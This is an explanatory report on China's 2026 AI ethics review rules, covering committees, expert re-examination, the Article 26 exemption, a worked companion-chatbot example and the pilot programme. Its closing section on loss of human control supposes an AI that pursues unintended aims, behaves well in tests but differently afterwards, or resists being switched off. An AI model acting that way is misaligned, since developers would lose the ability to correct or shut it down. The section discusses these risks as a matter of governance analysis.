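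Outside experts re-examine the riskiest projects. This is a real safeguard, because the organisation does not choose the panel, its committee members cannot sit on it, and two experts on a panel of five can block approval. But the re-examination covers only seven kinds of research, and it depends on the organisation to report the project. The organisation's own ethics committee, which may be too lenient in its review, also decides whether the project falls into one of those kinds. Zhou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on such reports, because researchers may avoid review and institutions may overlook projects or report them late. A scientist willing to rely on a forged review document, as He Jiankui did, would be unlikely to report a project for a second review.

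Even when a project reaches the experts, Zhou and colleagues expect panels to apply different standards because of their limited experience. They also want stricter controls on conflicts of interest than having experts declare their own.

For projects not on the list, the main outside checks are the committee's external members and anyone's right to complain to the organisation or the authorities. Applicants can appeal against a rejection, but the Measures give research participants no right to appeal against an approval.

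More outside review would address the conflict of interest directly, because reviewers would not work for the organisation whose project they were judging. Zhou and colleagues suggest regional committees for smaller research institutes, and the Measures call for experiments with regional and specialist review centres. But a centre that depended on fees from applicants would have a financial incentive to approve their projects.

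## How artificial intelligence projects are reviewed

An AI project follows the same basic route as other research. The organisation's own committee decides first, and outside experts then review the riskiest work again. The Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or 2026 AI Measures, adapt this route to AI. They took effect on 20 March 2026, although MIIT published them only at the start of April. They cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The 2023 Measures still apply to matters the AI rules do not cover.

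Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, calls the guidelines the country's first dedicated regulations. That is fair for ethics review, but China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and synthetic media since 2023, and the guidelines overlap with those older rules.

### MIIT's lead and the 2025 draft

MOST still coordinates ethics supervision across all fields. For AI, MIIT leads the work with other departments. It interprets the Measures and, with MOST, maintains the list of AI work that needs expert re-examination. MIIT knows the industry well, but it is also responsible for promoting its growth. Its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), twice presents a lighter compliance burden for companies as a benefit of the rules.

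MIIT had released a draft for public comment in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final title replaced "management services" with "review and services", which is more accurate, since more than half of the articles deal with review. The draft listed eleven bodies, and ten issued the final text. The Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Financial Regulatory Administration dropped out, and the Ministry of Education joined. CAST is listed last in both versions.

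A more important change than the new title concerns which organisations must set up an AI ethics committee. The draft required this only of organisations with the "necessary prerequisites". The final version drops that condition and refers to the 2023 Measures, which require a committee at any organisation doing ethically sensitive research.

Another change, by contrast, appears to narrow the risks that applicants must assess. The draft required them to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as those of intended use, but the final text mentions only the technology's expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse, but an applicant who omits misuse has arguably met the requirement.

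### Service centres

A service centre is an outside body that can review AI projects for organisations that have no committee or whose committee is not capable of the review. A researcher without an employer must use one. Provincial departments and ministries may set up centres within existing organisations and must supervise these centres. Each centre needs full-time staff who can carry out reviews, and it can also offer training and advice.

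The centres could fill a large gap, given how few companies in the 2024 survey had a committee. A government department may also hire a centre to run an expert re-examination. Under the draft, a centre could have re-examined a project it had reviewed itself, but the final text prohibits this. The Measures do not specify who pays for the centres, so the concern about reviewers who depend on applicants' fees remains.

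### The six criteria and the right of appeal

Committees and service centres judge AI projects on six points. The draft had five, with no separate point for privacy, and its last point covered both human wellbeing and staff qualifications.

| Criterion | What reviewers must ask |
|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | Does the work have scientific and social value, and do its benefits justify its risks? |
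| Fairness and justice | Are the training data and the design reasonable, and do the developers prevent bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Does the system cope with extreme or unfamiliar conditions, can users intervene in its operation, and are there plans for monitoring and emergencies? |
| Transparency and explainability | Do the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, workings and risks, and do they use technical means to make it easier to explain? |
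| Accountability | Do logs record enough to trace each stage of the data, algorithms and models, and are the staff qualified? |
| Privacy | Do the developers protect private data sufficiently, from collection to use? |

The criteria contain no error rate, test or pass mark, so two competent committees could read the same six questions and reach opposite decisions about the same product. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an English translation with commentary, describes the criteria as an "operationalized indicator system", which is too generous because an indicator needs a measure.

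An applicant has three working days after receiving a decision to appeal it. If the grounds are sufficient, the reviewers must decide again within seven working days. The deadlines are new, but the appeal still goes to the committee or centre that made the decision. Three working days is also very short for a company that wants to answer a technical objection with new tests.

### The AI work that needs a second review

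The 2026 list requires expert re-examination for the development of:

- human-machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or personal health.

The three AI entries on the 2023 list had essentially the same wording. The main change is that AI now has its own list, which MIIT and MOST can revise without reopening the entries on embryos and stem cells. They did not add general-purpose models or AI agents by name.

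The first entry is the hardest to interpret. "Integration" suggests devices that work closely with the body or brain, such as a brain-computer interface, but the emphasis on emotions could extend the entry to software that people talk to every day. The second entry is partly political. CSET's introduction to the draft describes the reviews as a check that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The last entry would presumably cover software that drives a car or sets a drug dose without a person confirming each step. None of the entries defines how strong an effect or how much autonomy qualifies, so committees have wide discretion.

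### Article 26

Under Article 26, a listed project may skip expert re-examination if it already falls under another form of registration, filing or approval that takes ethics into account. The article names three areas: deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. MIIT's reason for the exemption is that it spares companies a duplicate check.

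The exemption could be very wide. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that, under the older rules, providers must file a recommendation or deep-synthesis algorithm with the authorities if it can influence public opinion or mobilise society. The second entry on the list uses almost the same wording, so many of the systems it describes must already be filed. The second review might therefore apply mainly to systems that their developers never offer to the public.

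The Measures do not specify who decides whether a filing covers ethics. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. Such a requirement would link the two systems, but none of the 37 articles of the Measures contains it.

Expert re-examination covers research and development, while the filing duties apply to service providers. An exempt project could therefore be largely finished before anyone outside the company examined it.

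### A companion chatbot, step by step

Suppose a private company wants to build a chatbot that acts as a friend to lonely adults. It would remember their conversations and adapt its personality to keep them interested. The company has an ethics committee, and the project leader applies to it for review in the summer of 2027.

The application includes the usual risk assessment, emergency plan and written promise. It also describes the algorithms, training data sources, tests, finished product and intended users. The committee accepts the application as complete on Monday 5 July, so it normally has until 4 August to decide.

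The committee must also choose a review procedure. The company might present the chatbot as harmless entertainment, hoping to get the simplified review by two members. A careful committee would refuse the simplified review, because a product designed to become someone's friend can pose greater than everyday risks.

At its meeting on 26 July, the committee finds two problems. The company plans to measure success by the length of conversations, which rewards dependence, and it has no plan for users who mention suicide. The committee sends the project back for revision. The company has until 29 July to appeal. If it appeals on that day with good grounds, the committee must decide again by 9 August. The company chooses to revise the plan instead, and on 23 August the committee is satisfied with the changes.

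Next the committee decides whether the chatbot is on the list. It could reasonably decide either way, because the chatbot is meant to affect emotions strongly, but an app on a phone may not count as human-machine "integration". If the committee decides that the app does not count as integration, the company can start work.

If the committee decides that the chatbot is on the list, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The company applies to the provincial department on 30 August (a company owned by the central government would apply to a ministry) and should have the experts' opinion by 29 September. If the experts agree, the committee can give final approval the next day.

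Article 26 may remove this last stage. A chatbot open to the public is a generative AI service, and it may also fall under the 2026 rules on human-like interactive services that the Han Kun lawyers mention. If either set of rules requires a filing that covers ethics, the company can go ahead on the committee's 23 August approval. But the project is still on the list, so on a plain reading the committee must follow up on it every six months.

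| | Work can start | First follow-up normally due by |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 23 August 2027 | 23 August 2028 |
| On the list, with re-examination | 30 September 2027 | 30 March 2028 |
| On the list, with the Article 26 exemption | 23 August 2027 | 23 February 2028 |

The exemption saves the company about five weeks, but it also means the project gets no outside opinion under the Measures. If the chatbot later gained a feature that significantly changed the risks, such as a voice imitating a dead relative, the company would have to go back to its committee and, for a listed project, apply for re-examination.

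Recent guidance for robots would help the committee more than the six criteria. On 30 November 2026 MOST published ethics guidelines for the development of intelligent robots, which CCTV's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) summarises. Developers of robots for emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty leaving, and give users a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger attachment. The guidelines may not bind the maker of a phone chatbot, but the psychological risks are much the same and a committee could use the same tests.

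### The pilot programme

On 9 May 2026 MIIT launched a trial of the new system, which ran from 1 June to 30 November. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the trial was open to provinces with a national pilot zone for AI. Each of these provinces could nominate one or two cities. The article gives emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as examples of the risks that prompted the programme.

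SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports the pilot's targets in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. Cities were to help organisations set up committees, build service centres and try out reviews on real projects. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert re-examinations during the pilot and use the experience to help update the list. The whole programme was to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases.

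Three re-examinations in six months is a low target. It may reflect a cautious start, or an expectation that few projects would reach the experts once companies had used Article 26. The cities also write their own summary reports, and they have an incentive to report good results because successful regions receive publicity, funding and favourable policies.

MIIT has released little information about the results. At a press conference on 26 August, it confirmed that several cities were carrying out reviews, according to the Beijing News report *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), but the report does not give the number of projects reviewed or rejected. The number of rejections would be the most useful figure, because a trial in which committees approved every project would be weak evidence that the reviews work.

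### What CAST and its societies do

In the notice that accompanied the 2026 AI Measures, translated in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, CAST and the other nine issuers asked local science and technology associations and provincial departments for industry, education, health and other fields to implement the rules. This gives CAST's local network a more explicit instruction than it had under the 2023 Measures, though none of the articles gives the associations a particular task.

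The articles do not name CAST either, and as in 2023, it has no supervisory role. Scientific societies are more prominent. The Measures encourage them to help write and test ethics standards, study review methods and train specialists, and give them a role in educating the public. Article 34 also allows them to write detailed norms and guidelines for AI ethics review in their own fields.

Article 34 is the most promising of these openings, because someone has to turn the six criteria into tests for particular products. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the China Computer Federation, both members of CAST, have the expertise to do this for software, and the Chinese Medical Association could do it for diagnostic systems. The medical association's ethics branch discussed AI at its 2026 conference, as Zhang Fan (2026) reports in *AI与伦理*, but a conference discussion does not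 give hospital committees tests they can apply. The new China Society for Science and Technology Ethics also plans to work on norms.

The state also issues the kind of detailed guidance that Article 34 invites from societies. The AI subcommittee of the National Ethics Committee drew up the robot guidelines, and MOST published them. A committee reviewing a project will probably give a ministry's document more weight than a society's.

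### Loss of human control

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could pursue aims its developers did not intend, and that people might be unable to correct it or shut it down. In principle, the Measures can address this risk. They apply to research as well as finished products, so a committee can examine a model before its release. The committee can also suspend a project whose risks have changed. The controllability criterion covers extreme situations, human intervention and emergency plans.

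The wording of the Measures fits ordinary product safety better than the risk of developers losing control of a model. Reviewers must ask whether users can intervene in a system's basic operation, but they need not ask whether developers could still control a model that behaved well in tests but differently afterwards, or one that resisted being switched off. The Measures also do not require tests for dangerous abilities or set a point at which development must stop.

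The list has a similar gap for general-purpose models. Its entry on autonomy covers systems built for settings that involve safety or health risks, and a general-purpose model is not built for any one setting. Such a model is more likely to need re-examination because it can influence public opinion, but Article 26 may then exempt it. Outside experts could therefore never review the most capable models, or review them mainly because of their political influence.

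Geopolitechs is more favourable. It finds the criteria broadly similar to the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act, but with more emphasis on controllability and risk prevention. It also compares the continuing reviews to the regulation of medicines. That comparison makes the Measures look better than they are, because an AI company's own committee can approve most of its projects, whereas a drug company cannot approve its own drug.

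Chinese commentators increasingly treat autonomy as a risk in itself. *防风险，AI要有伦理边界* (Wang Jing, 2026), a commentary in a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Party's propaganda department, argues that AI needs more careful ethical scrutiny as it becomes more autonomous. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence. At its August press conference, MIIT promised to keep working on value alignment (making AI systems act on human values) so that people remain in control of AI.

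The robot guidelines come closer to addressing the problem than the Measures do. Under them, developers of highly autonomous robots that keep learning should monitor whether the learning makes human supervision less effective, limit what the robot may decide alone, and specify when a person must confirm an action. MIIT could set similar requirements for AI agents without bodies, either in a future version of the criteria or by adding an entry to the list.

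Even with better questions, reviewers would still need to be able to judge the answers. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert who wants companies and universities to develop technical tools for ethics governance, including methods for explaining how AI systems reach their results. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University told Zhang Fan that ethics committees vary widely in ability and should at least hire independent advisers when they lack expertise. Liu was talking about medicine, where committees have far more experience than in AI. At a company training an advanced model, the only people who understand it well enough to review it may be the ones building it.
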